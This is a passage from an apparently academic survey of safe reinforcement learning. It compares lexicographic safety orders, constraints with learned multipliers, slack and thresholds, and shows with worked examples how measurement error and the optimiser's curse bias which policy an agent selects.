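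Their proof assumes that every entry, including safety, has a discount factor below 1. A plain failure probability has no discount, so an engineer would have to discount later failures a little to use the theorem as stated. With γ = 0.99, a failure at step 100 counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. The agent could then improve its safety score by postponing failures rather than preventing them.

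### Filtering actions by safety

Skalse and colleagues turn the rule into a learning algorithm. The agent keeps two tables of estimates. Q_c(s, a) is the future cost it expects after taking action a in state s, and Q_r(s, a) is the future reward. At each step it does the following:

1. Find the lowest Q_c of any action available in the present state.
2. Discard every action whose Q_c is more than a tolerance τ above that minimum.
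3. Among the actions left, take one with the highest Q_r, again to within τ.

Occasionally the agent takes a random action instead, in order to explore.

The filter also affects how the agent learns the reward table. After moving from s to s′ and receiving reward r, the agent updates

Q_r(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q_r(s, a) + α·(r + γ·max Q_r(s′, a′)),

where α is a step size and the maximum covers only the actions a′ that pass the cost filter in s′. Suppose that a dangerous shortcut from s′ earns 100 and the safe road earns 5. An unrestricted maximum would credit the agent with 100 for reaching s′, although it will always take the road. Gabor and colleagues had already warned against this mistake.

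Their own algorithm was the same method with τ = 0. That causes trouble when the agent has to learn the costs, because its estimates for two equally safe actions will almost never be exactly equal. A filter without tolerance would discard one of them by accident, possibly the one with the higher reward. But a tolerance that is too large lets less safe actions through. In a single choice between A and B, a τ of 0.0005 would leave only A, while a τ of 0.002 would leave both, and the agent would choose B for its higher reward.

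Skalse and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to a lexicographically optimal policy under five conditions. The sets of states and actions must be finite, rewards must be bounded, and either future rewards are discounted or every run eventually ends. The agent must try every action in every state infinitely often, with suitably shrinking step sizes. Finally, τ must be positive but smaller than every gap between the true values of two actions in the same state.

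Nobody can check this last condition before training, because it depends on the true action values, which the agent is trying to learn. The condition as written also rules out exact ties, since a tie is a gap of zero and no positive τ is smaller than that. Reward is used only to break ties, so read literally, the theorem covers only problems in which reward never affects the choice. The proof still works if τ only has to be smaller than every nonzero gap, which is probably what Skalse and colleagues intended.

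They expect the algorithm to behave well whenever τ is small, and they support this with a guarantee for any τ. In the long run, the policy's expected cost exceeds the lowest possible cost by at most τ/(1 − γ). This is because each choice can add at most τ to the future cost, and a choice made at step t is discounted by γ^t, so the total is at most

τ + γτ + γ²τ + … = τ/(1 − γ).

An agent can lose this much if, at every step, one action has a cost of zero and another has a cost of τ. Both actions pass the filter, so the agent may take the second one every time.

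With γ = 0.99, the total loss can reach 100 times the tolerance τ. If τ is 0.001, an agent able to keep its cost at 0.020 could settle at 0.120. Guaranteeing a total loss of no more than 0.001 requires a τ of 0.00001, and the learned costs must then be accurate enough to compare differences that small.

Expected reward also falls short of the lexicographic optimum by at most τ/(1 − γ). No such bound holds for a third objective or any below it, because a looser filter can admit an action that is excellent on the second objective, whatever its value on the third.

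Skalse and colleagues suggest making τ a fraction of the best action's value when the scale of the reward is unknown, or letting it shrink during training. It must shrink more slowly than the errors in the estimates, or the filter will again separate actions that are really tied.

Researchers still use the same kind of filter. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025), a planner with a known model of its environment applies the filter one objective at a time, starting with the worst single cost along a route. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), an agent chooses actions first by their expected number of norm violations and last by reward.

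Lexicographic optimisation does not ensure safety while the agent is learning. The agent must try dangerous actions as well as safe ones, and early in training the filter relies on cost estimates that may be badly wrong. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) contrasts the guarantees of Skalse and colleagues with methods that block, replace or correct an unsafe action just before the agent carries it out. Those methods can put safety first during learning, although some rely on learned models to decide what is unsafe.

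### Holding safety in place with a multiplier

An agent that chooses a steering angle can't list all its actions and filter them. For such problems, Skalse and colleagues adjust the policy's parameters directly. The policy first learns to reduce cost until the cost stops falling, and the algorithm records the level it has reached, k. It then maximises reward subject to J_c(π) ≤ k + τ, using a multiplier:

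λ ← max(0, λ + η(Ĵ_c − k − τ))

This is the constrained method of the previous section, except that training finds the limit and the designer does not have to choose it.

The tolerance is necessary here because no policy can be safer than the safest one, so with a limit of exactly k, Slater's condition would fail and there might be no finite multiplier. In the example, k is 0.020. If τ is 0.0005, the limit is 0.0205, and the best policy is an even mixture of A and B, with an expected reward of 25 and a supporting multiplier of 30,000. As τ shrinks, the mixture approaches A.

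Optimising safety fully before starting on reward can be slow, so the algorithm trains on both at once, with step sizes β₁ for safety and β₂ for reward. Each update moves the policy's parameters by β₁ + λβ₂ times the direction that improves safety, plus β₂ times the direction that improves reward. Safety thus has β₁/β₂ + λ times the weight of reward. The theory requires β₂ to shrink faster than β₁, so safety's relative weight grows without limit during training.

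The guarantee depends on the underlying learning algorithm. If that algorithm finds only a local optimum, meaning a policy that no small change improves, the lexicographic version also finds only a local optimum. For example, if training on cost stalls at 0.05 although 0.020 is possible, the recorded level is 0.05, and the agent can maximise reward at that level of danger. Skalse and colleagues saw something similar in a hard driving task and describe it as failing gracefully, but a designer who wanted safety above all might prefer an agent that refused to drive.

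Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023), in *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, object that constrained methods of this kind still trade one objective against another. This is true during training, when the policy follows a weighted sum of safety and reward and the weight on safety may still be too low. Their method extends the filter to continuous actions. It learns the top objective first, keeping as many near-optimal actions available as possible, and then learns the next objective using only those actions. *LPPG-RL* (2025) instead corrects each update by looking for a direction that respects the higher-priority objectives.

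Training on recorded data removes the danger of exploration. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a network twice on the same records, first to minimise safety cost and then to maximise reward. The reward phase could overwrite what the network learned about safety, so a multiplier penalises cost there as well. But this multiplier enforces a limit that the designer sets in advance, and any policy within the limit counts as safe enough. This makes the reward phase an ordinary constrained problem.

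### The weight that imitates a strict order

A plain weighted sum, J_r − λJ_c, can sometimes give the same answer as a lexicographic order. For A to beat a less safe policy π, the weight has to satisfy

λ > (J_r(π) − J_r(A)) / (J_c(π) − J_c(A)).

The right-hand side is about 1,556 for policy E, 1,667 for C and 30,000 for B. B has a much lower reward than C or E, but its failure probability is so close to A's that it requires by far the largest weight.

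A finite problem with discounting has finitely many deterministic policies, so some finite weight always works. To calculate it, however, an engineer needs to know how close the policies' true costs can be to each other, which is as hard to know in advance as the gaps that limit τ. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that a simple scalar reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed.

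With continuous actions, there may be no weight that reproduces the lexicographic solution. Suppose an agent can take any extra risk x on top of 0.020 and earns a reward of 10 + 100√x. The reward per unit of extra risk then grows without limit as x approaches zero. At weight λ, the best extra risk is (50/λ)², which is about 0.000003 when λ is 30,000. A larger weight makes it smaller but never zero, whereas the lexicographic solution takes no extra risk.

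No other formula for combining the two numbers can reproduce the order in general. Suppose cost and reward can each take any value between 0 and 1, and a function f gives every pair a single score that preserves the lexicographic order. For each cost, the scores for rewards of 0 and 1 are the ends of an interval, and intervals for different costs cannot overlap. Each interval contains a fraction, so every cost would have its own fraction. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so f cannot exist.

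Rietz and colleagues do find a scalar form for their version of the problem, but it assigns minus infinity, which isn't an ordinary number, to any action that fails the safety filter. Every other action keeps its reward value. The agent can calculate these values only after it has learned which actions pass the filter.

Engineers often guess a large weight. *LPPG-RL* criticises this because it requires extreme weights and a search over possible trade-offs, and still does not guarantee that the higher priority holds. Large weights also make learning harder. At λ = 30,000, the penalty for one failure is 30,000, while average rewards are between 10 and 80, so differences in reward hardly show in the training signal.

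*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* describes a less arbitrary method by Nangue Tasse and colleagues, who set the penalty for ending in an unsafe state based on how much control the environment gives the agent over where it goes and on the environment's diameter (roughly, how long it can take to get from one state to another). They aim for a penalty just strong enough that the best policy also minimises the probability of ending in an unsafe state.

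### Thirty units of reward for one failure in a thousand

By choosing A over B, the lexicographic agent gives up about 30,000 units of reward over a thousand runs to prevent one failure. It would make the same choice if B's failure probability were only a billionth higher than A's, or if B earned a million times as much. Choosing A is plainly a bad decision if a failure only dents a bumper.

Defenders of the strict order reply that some harms can't be offset by any amount of reward. If a failure kills someone, a designer may be unwilling to name an amount of reward that would make up for the death, but λ and the multiplier both set one. Setting a limit instead means deciding how many deaths are acceptable. Skalse and colleagues add the practical point that someone may want the safest possible policy without knowing how safe a policy can be in that environment. A limit chosen without this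 knowledge may be impossible to meet or far looser than necessary.

But refusing to set a rate of exchange between safety and reward can leave the agent doing nothing. Suppose it gains a fifth option, staying switched off, which produces no failures and no reward. This is now the lexicographic solution, however useful the other four policies are. A weight of about 1,905 is now enough to produce the same choice, because staying off is far safer than every other option, whereas the previous solution had a close competitor in B. A designer who wants the machine to do any work accepts some failures in return, so there must be some rate at which she would trade failures for work.

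The strict order is easiest to defend when many useful policies tie for the lowest harm. Gabor and colleagues noted that a second criterion is useful only if the first has several solutions. Shakerinava and colleagues suggest using the order to keep an AI system inside a sandbox, a closed environment from which it cannot affect the outside world. If the system can do most of its work without any chance of getting out, many policies tie at zero risk, and the system can choose among them by reward. If every useful policy carries a slightly different chance of escape, the system must choose the policy with the smallest chance, even if that policy does almost nothing.

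## Slack and thresholds: where the two formulations meet

A strict order can force an agent to choose the safest policy even if that policy does almost nothing. Slack relaxes the order. If J_min is the lowest true cost that any policy can reach, a slack of s makes every policy with a cost of at most J_min + s count as equally safe, and the agent chooses among them by reward:

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ J_min + s

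A lexicographic problem with slack s is a constrained problem with the limit d = J_min + s. In the example, J_min is 0.020, the failure probability of A. A slack of 0.005 gives a limit of 0.025, and B is the best single policy within it. A slack of 0.04 gives a limit of 0.06, so the answer is the same as before. The agent should use C if it must choose one policy, and a mixture of B and E if it can choose between policies at random.

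The slack has to be measured from the safest policy. If the agent instead compared policies in pairs and treated any difference in failure probability up to 0.04 as a tie, its preferences would form a cycle. It would prefer C to A and E to C on reward, but A to E on safety, because the failure probabilities of A and E differ by 0.045.

*Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs* (Miura, Wray and Zilberstein) uses the same equivalence for any number of ranked costs. The planner minimises the first cost alone and adds the first slack to the result to get the first limit. It then minimises the second cost under that limit, adds the second slack to get a second limit, and so on. Every problem in the series is feasible, because the policy found for one problem meets all the limits in the next. A larger slack on the first cost can still make the third cost worse,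 because it lets the planner reduce the second cost further, which tightens the second limit.

As in any constrained problem, the best policy within the slack may have to randomise. Miura and colleagues note that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently on every large problem.

### Relative slack, absolute limits and thresholds

*Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, by Alperen Tercan and Vinayak Prabhu, uses a traveller to illustrate the difference between slack and a fixed level. A traveller who wants the trip to take at most 20% longer than the fastest possible one is using slack, while one who wants to arrive within 30 minutes is using a fixed level, which may be impossible to meet.

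Miura and colleagues count guaranteed feasibility as an advantage of slack when nobody knows in advance what limit would be reasonable. But this also means that a slack constraint can be met however dangerous the safest policy is. If the safest policy failed in 30% of runs, a slack of 0.04 would allow failures in 34%, and training would proceed with no sign of a problem. With a limit of 0.06, the multiplier would keep rising, so the engineer could at least see that something was wrong.

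The allowance also depends on options the agent does not take. If the agent can stay switched off, J_min falls to 0. A slack of 0.04 then permits a failure probability of 0.04 instead of 0.06, so an agent that must choose one policy switches from C to B, although neither policy has changed. With a limit of 0.06, the agent still chooses C.

A thresholded order keeps the fixed level but always gives an answer. The designer sets a threshold t, and reductions in cost below t count for nothing. Policy π ranks above π′ if

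max(J_c(π), t) < max(J_c(π′), t),

or if these two numbers are equal and J_r(π) > J_r(π′). The hungry donkey's cut-off on food was a threshold of this kind. If some policy meets the threshold, the problem is the constrained one with d = t. If none does, the agent minimises cost, and reward only breaks ties, as in a strict order.

The table shows which single policy each rule selects.

| Rule | From A, B, C and E | With the option of staying off |
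|---|---|---|
| Limit 0.06 | C | C |
| Threshold 0.06 | C | C |
| Slack 0.04 | C | B |
| Limit 0.015 | No solution | Off |
| Threshold 0.015 | A | Off |
| Slack 0.005 | B | Off |

Subtracting t from max(J_c, t) leaves max(0, J_c − t), the excess used in a violation penalty. A thresholded order therefore ranks policies by their excess first and by reward second. In the example, for each threshold, 0.06 and 0.015, a violation penalty with any μ above 30,000 selects the same single policy from A, B, C and E as the thresholded order.

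### Dividing the slack between actions

*Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, 2015) added slack to lexicographic MDPs and let the order of the objectives depend on the state. Wray et al. considered a strict order too rigid because it rules out accepting even a minimal risk in exchange for a large saving.

They tested the model on real road maps, with a car that can drive itself only on main roads. While the driver is alert, the planner minimises travel time, with a slack of ten extra seconds to favour roads where the car can drive itself. Once the driver is tired, the planner minimises fatigue first. On streets north of Boston Common, it chose a direct route for an alert driver and a longer, mostly self-driven route for a tired driver.

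Wray and colleagues' algorithm filters actions one state at a time rather than applying the slack to the whole policy at once, so it requires a per-action slack, which they set to (1 − γ)s. If every action falls short by this full amount, the discounted shortfalls add up to s, by the same geometric sum that gave the bound for Skalse and colleagues' filter.

This protects against the worst case, but it can waste most of the slack. With γ = 0.99, a slack of 0.04 becomes 0.0004 per action. Suppose the agent picks one of the four policies with its first action and then has no further choices. The filter discards B, which is 0.001 worse than A, although the overall slack would permit even C. The rest of the slack is reserved for later decisions that never arise. To keep C, the designer would have to set the overall slack to 3, but a probability cannot exceed 1.

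A designer can give each action more slack, but then the guarantee no longer holds. Tercan and Prabhu think slacks that satisfy the bound are generally too tight to express what users want, and report that Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein found looser ones useful in practice. Miura and colleagues compared the per-action filter with their own method, which applies the slack to the whole policy. In a simulated search for a survivor, the filter's rescue time and fuel use jumped as the slack grew, while their method traded one for the other gradually. They also note that the filter's policies can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy within the slack.

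Convergence needs a further assumption when the order of objectives varies between states. Wray and colleagues group the states by order and assume that the group with the largest error settles first and then stays fixed. They think this can hold when one group contains the goal and the others depend on it. They acknowledge that constrained MDPs may be more general, but defend their own model as a good compromise between what it can express and how hard it is to solve.

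### Why Q-learning loses its guarantee

Q-learning estimates the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. This relationship, the Bellman equation, only works if the best action in a state does not depend on how the agent got there. A threshold on total cost violates this condition, because an agent that has already used its allowance should be more careful than one in the same state that has not.

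Suppose the threshold is a total cost of 5, and the route offers two shortcuts, one after the other. Each has a cost of 4 and a reward of 10, and each has a safe alternative with zero cost and zero reward. At the first shortcut, the agent estimates a future cost of 4, assuming it will drive safely afterwards, so the shortcut is acceptable. At the second, it again estimates a future cost of 4, so that shortcut is acceptable too. The agent takes both and incurs a total cost of 8, which would be 80 with twenty shortcuts, although it could have stayed within the threshold by taking only one.

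Li and Czarnecki (2018), in *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, warn that policies found by thresholded Q-learning can fall arbitrarily far short of the threshold, even if some policy meets it from every state. For their simulated driver, they replaced the fixed threshold with a slack measured from the best action in each state, partly because neural network errors bias the clipped values. This bounds the shortfall again, but only loosely, by the sum of the slack allowed for every action.

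Adding the cost so far to the state would solve the problem with the shortcuts. The agent would then treat "at the second shortcut, with a cost so far of 4" as a separate state. But the number of states grows with the number of possible totals. Tercan and Prabhu suggest researching this approach.

Whether thresholded Q-learning works depends on when the agent receives the constrained objective's rewards. Vamplew and colleagues had already shown that it fails when the agent collects them along the way, as with the shortcuts. Dornheim (2022) states in *gTLO* that the method applies only if runs have a finite length and the constrained rewards arrive at the end. A penalty of 1 for a run that ends in failure arrives at the end, but time spent speeding adds up during the run.

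Tercan and Prabhu found another failure, which occurs when the constrained reward arrives at the end of an episode but the agent can delay that end. Their maze has a goal two steps from the start, with a bad tile in between. The first objective is to reach the goal, and the second is to avoid bad tiles. A four-step detour satisfies both.

If the threshold equals the full reward for reaching the goal, discounting puts the value of every action except the final step below it. The agent therefore optimizes only for speed and crosses the bad tile. Without discounting, every action meets the threshold because the agent could always reach the goal later, so it never has to go there.

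Slack does not help. Suppose the goal is worth 1 and γ is 0.99. Taking the detour lowers the discounted value from 0.99 to 0.99³, a loss of about 0.020. An agent next to the goal that bumps into a wall wastes one step and loses 0.010. Any slack that permits the detour also permits bumping into the wall, and the agent can do so forever because the filter checks each action separately. A slack that permits only the detour exists only if γ is below about 0.62, but engineers usually set γ close to 1.

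In a longer maze, the agent passes four rows of bad tiles, and avoiding any row takes two extra steps. The first and last rows carry a high penalty and the middle two a lower one, so a sensible agent might avoid only the first and last. A fixed threshold that permits the first detour also permits all the later ones, because values rise as the agent nears the goal. A slack that permits the last detour also permits all the earlier ones, because discounting makes the loss in value from a detour smaller when the agent is farther from the goal.

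Tercan and Prabhu also tried estimating values from the actions the agent would take, instead of assuming it would take the best ones. The policy then oscillated constantly.

### Following gradients and solving problems in series

Tercan and Prabhu's alternative adjusts the policy's parameters directly, without needing a table of action values. It uses the gradient of each objective, which is the direction in which a small change improves that objective fastest. The algorithm improves the first objective until it meets its threshold, then works on the next. If following the second objective's gradient would harm the first, the algorithm uses the nearest direction that would not.

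Suppose safety improves fastest to the east and reward to the north-west. The direction closest to north-west that does not reduce safety is due north, but on a curved surface, a step of any finite size north can still reduce safety. The algorithm therefore keeps the direction within an angle of 90° − φ from the safety gradient. With φ at 10°, the policy moves 10° east of north, giving up some reward to gain a little safety at each step. If no direction respects all the earlier objectives, the algorithm stops. In an optional version, it ignores any earlier objective that is comfortably past its threshold, so that it can use up the surplus.

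Tercan and Prabhu prove that, for concave, smooth objectives and small enough steps, the current objective improves without any earlier one getting worse. Objectives are rarely concave when the policy is a neural network. In a maze, 7 of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded in at least 90% of test episodes when avoiding bad tiles came first, but only 4 of 10 did when reaching the goal came first. Thresholded Q-learning fails completely on these tasks, but an engineer still could not rely on any one training run of the new method. In a third task, with six objectives, the method found the desired solution only with a suitable φ, and projection with φ at zero failed.

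Tercan and Prabhu also describe how constrained solvers could handle a thresholded order. If some policy meets all the thresholds, their ranking makes no difference, and the problem is an ordinary constrained one. Otherwise the solver checks whether any policy meets the first threshold, then the first two together, and so on until no policy meets them all. It then keeps the earlier thresholds as limits and gets as close as possible to the last one added. This requires solving at most about one constrained problem per objective, or fewer with a binary search. With one cost and one reward, the solver minimises the cost and, if the result is within the threshold, maximises reward with the threshold as the limit.

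### Switching between cost and reward

Some methods neither learn a multiplier nor filter actions. Xu, Liang and Lan (2020), in *CRPO*, propose a rule that pursues one objective at a time. Each round has two steps:

1. Estimate the cost Ĵ_c of the current policy.
2. If Ĵ_c ≤ d + h, where h is a small tolerance, add the policy to a list and change it slightly to increase reward. Otherwise change it slightly to reduce cost.

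At the end, the method draws a policy at random from the list.

Unlike an ordinary multiplier, CRPO does not accumulate past violations, so it returns to maximizing reward as soon as the estimate passes the test. Xu and colleagues prove that, for small problems, both the shortfall in reward and the excess over the limit shrink in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds, so halving them takes four times as many rounds. With a neural network, part of the error depends on the network's width, and halving that part under their bound takes a network roughly 256 times as wide.

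CRPO was tested on two standard control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a jointed arm, each with two costs. Averaged over ten seeds, it kept the costs almost exactly at their limits. A multiplier method with the best step size found was sometimes too strict and sometimes too lax, and it earned less reward. The tasks are small, and the comparison did not include the PID controller, which also responds faster than an ordinary multiplier.

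It is not obvious which family CRPO belongs to. Each round looks lexicographic, since reward counts for nothing while the estimate is over the limit. Over many rounds, however, a rate of exchange reappears. Suppose the agent keeps a score for each of the four policies and chooses among them with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores. This is the update that Xu and colleagues analyse, applied to a single choice. A reward round adds αJ_r to each score, and a cost round subtracts αJ_c. If the scores start at zero, then after n_r reward rounds and n_c cost rounds each score is

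αn_r(J_r − (n_c/n_r)J_c).

The ratio n_c/n_r acts as λ. To keep the failure probability near 0.06, the agent must keep mixing B and E, which requires about 909 cost rounds for every reward round. This ratio matches the optimal multiplier, although nobody set or learned it explicitly.

CRPO is therefore a constrained method when some policy can meet the limit. When none can, as with a limit of 0.015 and a very small tolerance, every round reduces cost and the agent moves towards A, as a thresholded order would require. But no policy passes the test, so the method as written has an empty list and returns no policy. An engineer would have to use the last policy, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

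With several costs, CRPO also ignores their priority, because it may reduce any cost that is over its limit. It would follow a thresholded order more closely if it always reduced the highest-ranked cost among those over their limits. Even then, it would let a reward step push a cost over its limit and bring it back down in later rounds, whereas Tercan and Prabhu's method tries to choose a step that doesn't push it over.

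## What measurement error does to the policy each method chooses

All the methods described so far use the measured cost Ĵ_c. A strict lexicographic order compares the measured costs of policies with each other, while a constraint compares each policy's measured cost with a fixed limit. The same measurement error can therefore change the policy chosen under one rule but not the other.

### A thousand trials per policy

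Suppose an engineer knows the rewards of the four policies (10 for A, 40 for B, 60 for C and 80 for E) but has to estimate each failure probability from 1,000 runs. The true probabilities are 0.020, 0.021, 0.050 and 0.065, respectively. The figures below use a normal approximation for the estimates. Exact binomial calculations would change them by at most a few percentage points.

The true difference between A and B is only 0.001, but the standard error of the difference between their estimates is about 0.0063, so the test ranks them wrongly about 44% of the time. With a limit of 0.06, C is within the limit but its estimate exceeds it about 7% of the time, and E is over the limit but its estimate falls below it about 26% of the time. If the agent must choose a single policy, it chooses as follows.

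| Policy chosen | Strict order | Limit 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 56% | 0% |
| B | 44% | 5% |
| C | under 0.1% | 69% |
| E | 0% | 26% |

With the strict order, the agent chooses between A and B almost at random, but choosing B by mistake adds only one failure per thousand runs and brings 30 more units of reward. With the limit, the agent is right more often, but its most common mistake is to choose a policy that breaks the limit.

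Applying the limit reliably takes far fewer runs than ranking the policies reliably. Reducing the chance of accepting E to 5% takes about 6,600 runs per policy, while reducing the chance of misranking A and B to 5% takes about 109,000.

The engineer will not notice the mistake from E's test result. E's true failure probability is 0.065, but when E passes, its measured failure probability averages about 0.055, because only the luckier tests pass. E then seems to have a comfortable margin.

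Noise can also lead the engineer to conclude that no policy is safe enough when some are. With a limit of 0.022, both A and B comply, but both estimates exceed the limit about 13% of the time.

### What a bound on the error guarantees

Suppose that the measured cost of every policy is within ε of its true cost. Let π* be a policy with the lowest true cost, J_min, and let π̂ be the policy with the lowest measured cost. Then

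J_c(π̂) ≤ Ĵ_c(π̂) + ε ≤ Ĵ_c(π*) + ε ≤ J_min + 2ε.

The first and last steps use the bound on the error, and the middle step holds because π̂ has the lowest measured cost. The agent can lose the full 2ε if the safest policy's measured cost is ε too high and the measured cost of a policy that is 2ε worse is ε too low.

No similar bound exists for reward. Suppose a second policy is exactly as safe as policy A but earns 90 instead of 10. With exact costs, a strict order selects the second policy. With noisy costs, the two almost never tie, so the agent chooses between them by chance and earns about 50 on average. The loss can be as large as the difference in reward between equally safe policies. It is therefore most serious when many useful policies tie for the lowest cost, which is when a strict order is easiest to defend.

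Slack restores a guarantee on reward. If the agent accepts every policy whose measured cost is within s of the lowest measured cost, and s is at least 2ε, it accepts all the truly safest policies and earns at least as much reward as any of them. But its true cost can be as high as J_min + s + 2ε.

A limit gives a simpler bound. The chosen policy π has Ĵ_c(π) ≤ d, so its true cost J_c(π) is at most d + ε. Every policy with a true cost of at most d − ε is certain to pass, so the agent earns at least the best reward among those policies. With d = 0.06 and ε = 0.005, C always passes, and the reward is at least 60.

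The strict order has the lower worst-case cost when J_min + 2ε < d + ε, that is, when ε < d − J_min. In the example, d − J_min is 0.04, so the limit has the lower worst-case cost once ε exceeds 0.04.

Normal errors have no firm bound, but with 1,000 runs per policy, all four estimates fall within ε = 0.018 of their true values about 97% of the time. When they do, the worst-case cost is 0.056 for the strict order and 0.078 for the limit. The strict order's worst case is very pessimistic here, because the policies it selects have an average true cost of 0.0204.

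### Errors that all policies share

Now suppose the estimates contain no random error but are all 0.005 too low. This could happen if engineers test the policies in a simulator that omits tyre bursts, which cause failure in one run in 200 whichever policy the agent follows. The estimates for the four policies are then 0.015, 0.016, 0.045 and 0.060.

A still has the lowest reading, so the strict order still selects it. But E now just meets the limit of 0.06, so the agent constrained by that limit chooses E. If every reading equals the true cost plus a constant b, a measured limit of d allows a true cost of up to d − b. Here b is −0.005, so the true limit is 0.065. The effect on reward depends on λ*, the rate at which reward rises as the limit is loosened. If every cost read 0.005 too high instead, an agent that can mix policies would lose about 4.5 units of reward.

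A constant bias in measured cost does not change which policy a lexicographic method with slack chooses, because the lowest measured cost shifts by the same amount as all the others. The choice also stays the same under a fixed penalty weight, since every policy's score changes equally. The bias can change the choice when the multiplier is learned, because training adjusts the multiplier until the measured cost meets a fixed limit.

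An error shared by all policies can still differ in size between them. If a detector misses one failure in five under every policy, the readings are 0.016, 0.0168, 0.040 and 0.052. The table compares the single policy that each rule selects.

| Rule | Exact costs | Every cost 0.005 too low | One failure in five missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict order | A | A | A |
| Slack 0.04 | C | C | E |
| Fixed weight λ = 1,000 | B | B | E |
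| Limit 0.06 | C | E | E |

When the detector misses one failure in five, a measured slack of 0.04 corresponds to a true slack of 0.05, and a weight of 1,000 acts like a weight of 800. Only the strict order, of the four rules, depends purely on ranking, so its choice stays the same under any distortion as long as a higher true cost always gives a higher reading.

This condition applies to the expected costs of whole policies. The cost model from the earlier example, which ranks every run correctly but scores a cost of 40 as 5, can fail this condition. Suppose one policy has a cost of 3 in every run, and another has a cost of 1 in nine runs out of ten and 40 in the tenth. Their expected costs are 3 and 4.9, but the model rates the second policy at 1.4, so the strict order selects it.

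### Errors that differ between policies

An error in one policy's measured failure probability can lead either rule to choose the wrong policy, but the two rules are vulnerable to different policies. We can add two policies to the example, each with a true failure probability of 0.30. Policy F earns a reward of 5 and has a measured failure probability of 0.015, perhaps because it drives where the sensors cannot detect its collisions. Policy G earns 100 and has a measured failure probability of 0.055.

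If F joins the original four policies, an agent with a strict order chooses it because its reading is the lowest. An agent with a limit of 0.06 does not, because C and others have higher rewards. If G joins instead, the agent with a strict order still chooses A, while the agent with the limit chooses G because it passes the limit and has the highest reward.

A strict order thus makes the agent choose the policy with the lowest risk reading, so a policy whose risk is severely underestimated can win even if it is useless. A limit leads the agent to high-reward policies whose risk is underestimated. A dangerous policy also needs a smaller error to meet the limit than to beat A, because a reading of 0.06 meets the limit but only a reading below 0.020 beats A.

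The limit's weakness matters most when more dangerous policies tend to earn more reward. In driving, higher speeds save time and cause crashes, so many policies just over the limit will have higher rewards than any policy within it. Gao and colleagues describe the same problem for learned cost critics. When the critic underestimates cost, the agent treats high-reward actions that break the constraint as safe. The critic then uses those low estimates to update its estimates for earlier states, so the error accumulates.

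### The optimiser's curse

Errors can differ between policies even when the sensor isn't faulty. If an engineer compares enough policies, random error will make some of them look much safer than they are. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the option with the best estimate will on average turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased.

Ben-Haim (2019) proves in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* that when a method chooses the policy with the lowest measured cost, that measurement is on average no higher than the policy's true cost. The lowest measurement is never higher than the measurement for the truly safest policy, which averages that policy's true cost, J_min. The lowest measurement therefore averages at most J_min, while the chosen policy's true cost is at least J_min. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the same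 optimistic bias for any decision that minimises an average over a sample.

Smith and Winkler calculate the size of this effect for equally good options with independent, normally distributed errors. The best estimate is too optimistic by an average of 0.85 standard deviations with three options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. If ten policies all have a failure probability of 0.020 and the engineer tests each one 1,000 times, the lowest measured failure rate will average about 0.013. Choosing that policy doesn't make the agent less safe, since all ten are equally safe, but the engineer will expect a third fewer failures than occur.

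Expected disappointment shrinks as the options become easier to tell apart, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected a simulation error in their results for three options evenly spaced in value. With a spacing of one standard deviation, the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations rather than the original 0.22, and the best option is chosen 73% of the time. With a spacing of three standard deviations, the expected disappointment is 0.07 and the best option is chosen 98% of the time.

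A and B are only about 0.2 standard deviations apart, so the curse is nearly as strong as it can be with two options. The lower of their two readings averages 0.018, but the chosen policy's true failure probability averages 0.0204.

Choosing from many policies can also make the choice worse. Suppose A competes with a thousand policies that each fail in 4% of runs, and the engineer tests every policy 1,000 times. Any one rival has less than a 1% chance of showing a lower measured failure rate than A, but the chance that at least one of the thousand does is about a third. When that happens, the strict order selects a policy that fails twice as often as A.

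A limit can lead to a bad choice in the same way. Suppose the thousand extra policies each fail in 8% of runs and earn 90. Each has just under a 1% chance of appearing to meet the limit of 0.06, so about nine will probably pass. An agent that chooses the highest-reward policy among those that pass is then almost certain to break the limit. Both examples assume independent measurement errors.

Smith and Winkler point out that positively correlated errors weaken the curse. In the earlier example with a cost critic and two equally costly actions, the lower estimate was too low on average because the errors were independent. If the errors were always equal, that estimate would be right on average. An engineer can therefore improve the comparisons that a strict order needs by testing all policies in the same weather and traffic. This helps little with enforcing a limit d, because unrepresentative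 conditions move every reading in the same direction relative to d.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the curse in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model proposes four new versions, and a greedy loop keeps the one that scores best on a small set of test questions if it beats the current version. In a preregistered study, the final score on those questions exceeded accuracy on 600 separate questions by 13 to 20 percentage points when the loop used 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it used 256.

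Hu and Tang also calculate the error in measured improvement when a candidate must pass a test as well as win a comparison. If the loop accepts a candidate that is one standard error worse than the current version, the candidate's measured improvement is too high by about 1.53 standard errors on average. E's result of 0.055 in the tests it passes comes from the same effect. Most candidates in Hu and Tang's experiments were harmful. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites, depending on the setting, improved on the current version.

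In theory, if every proposed change is slightly harmful, a loop that uses fresh questions each round will get steadily worse, even though every change it accepts appears to be an improvement. Hu and Tang saw such a decline in exploratory runs but not in the registered study. Their loops reuse questions, which may make further changes harder to accept because luck has already inflated the current version's score. Their experiments concern accuracy rather than safety, but the selection effect does not depend on what the score measures.

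### Noise in penalties and multipliers

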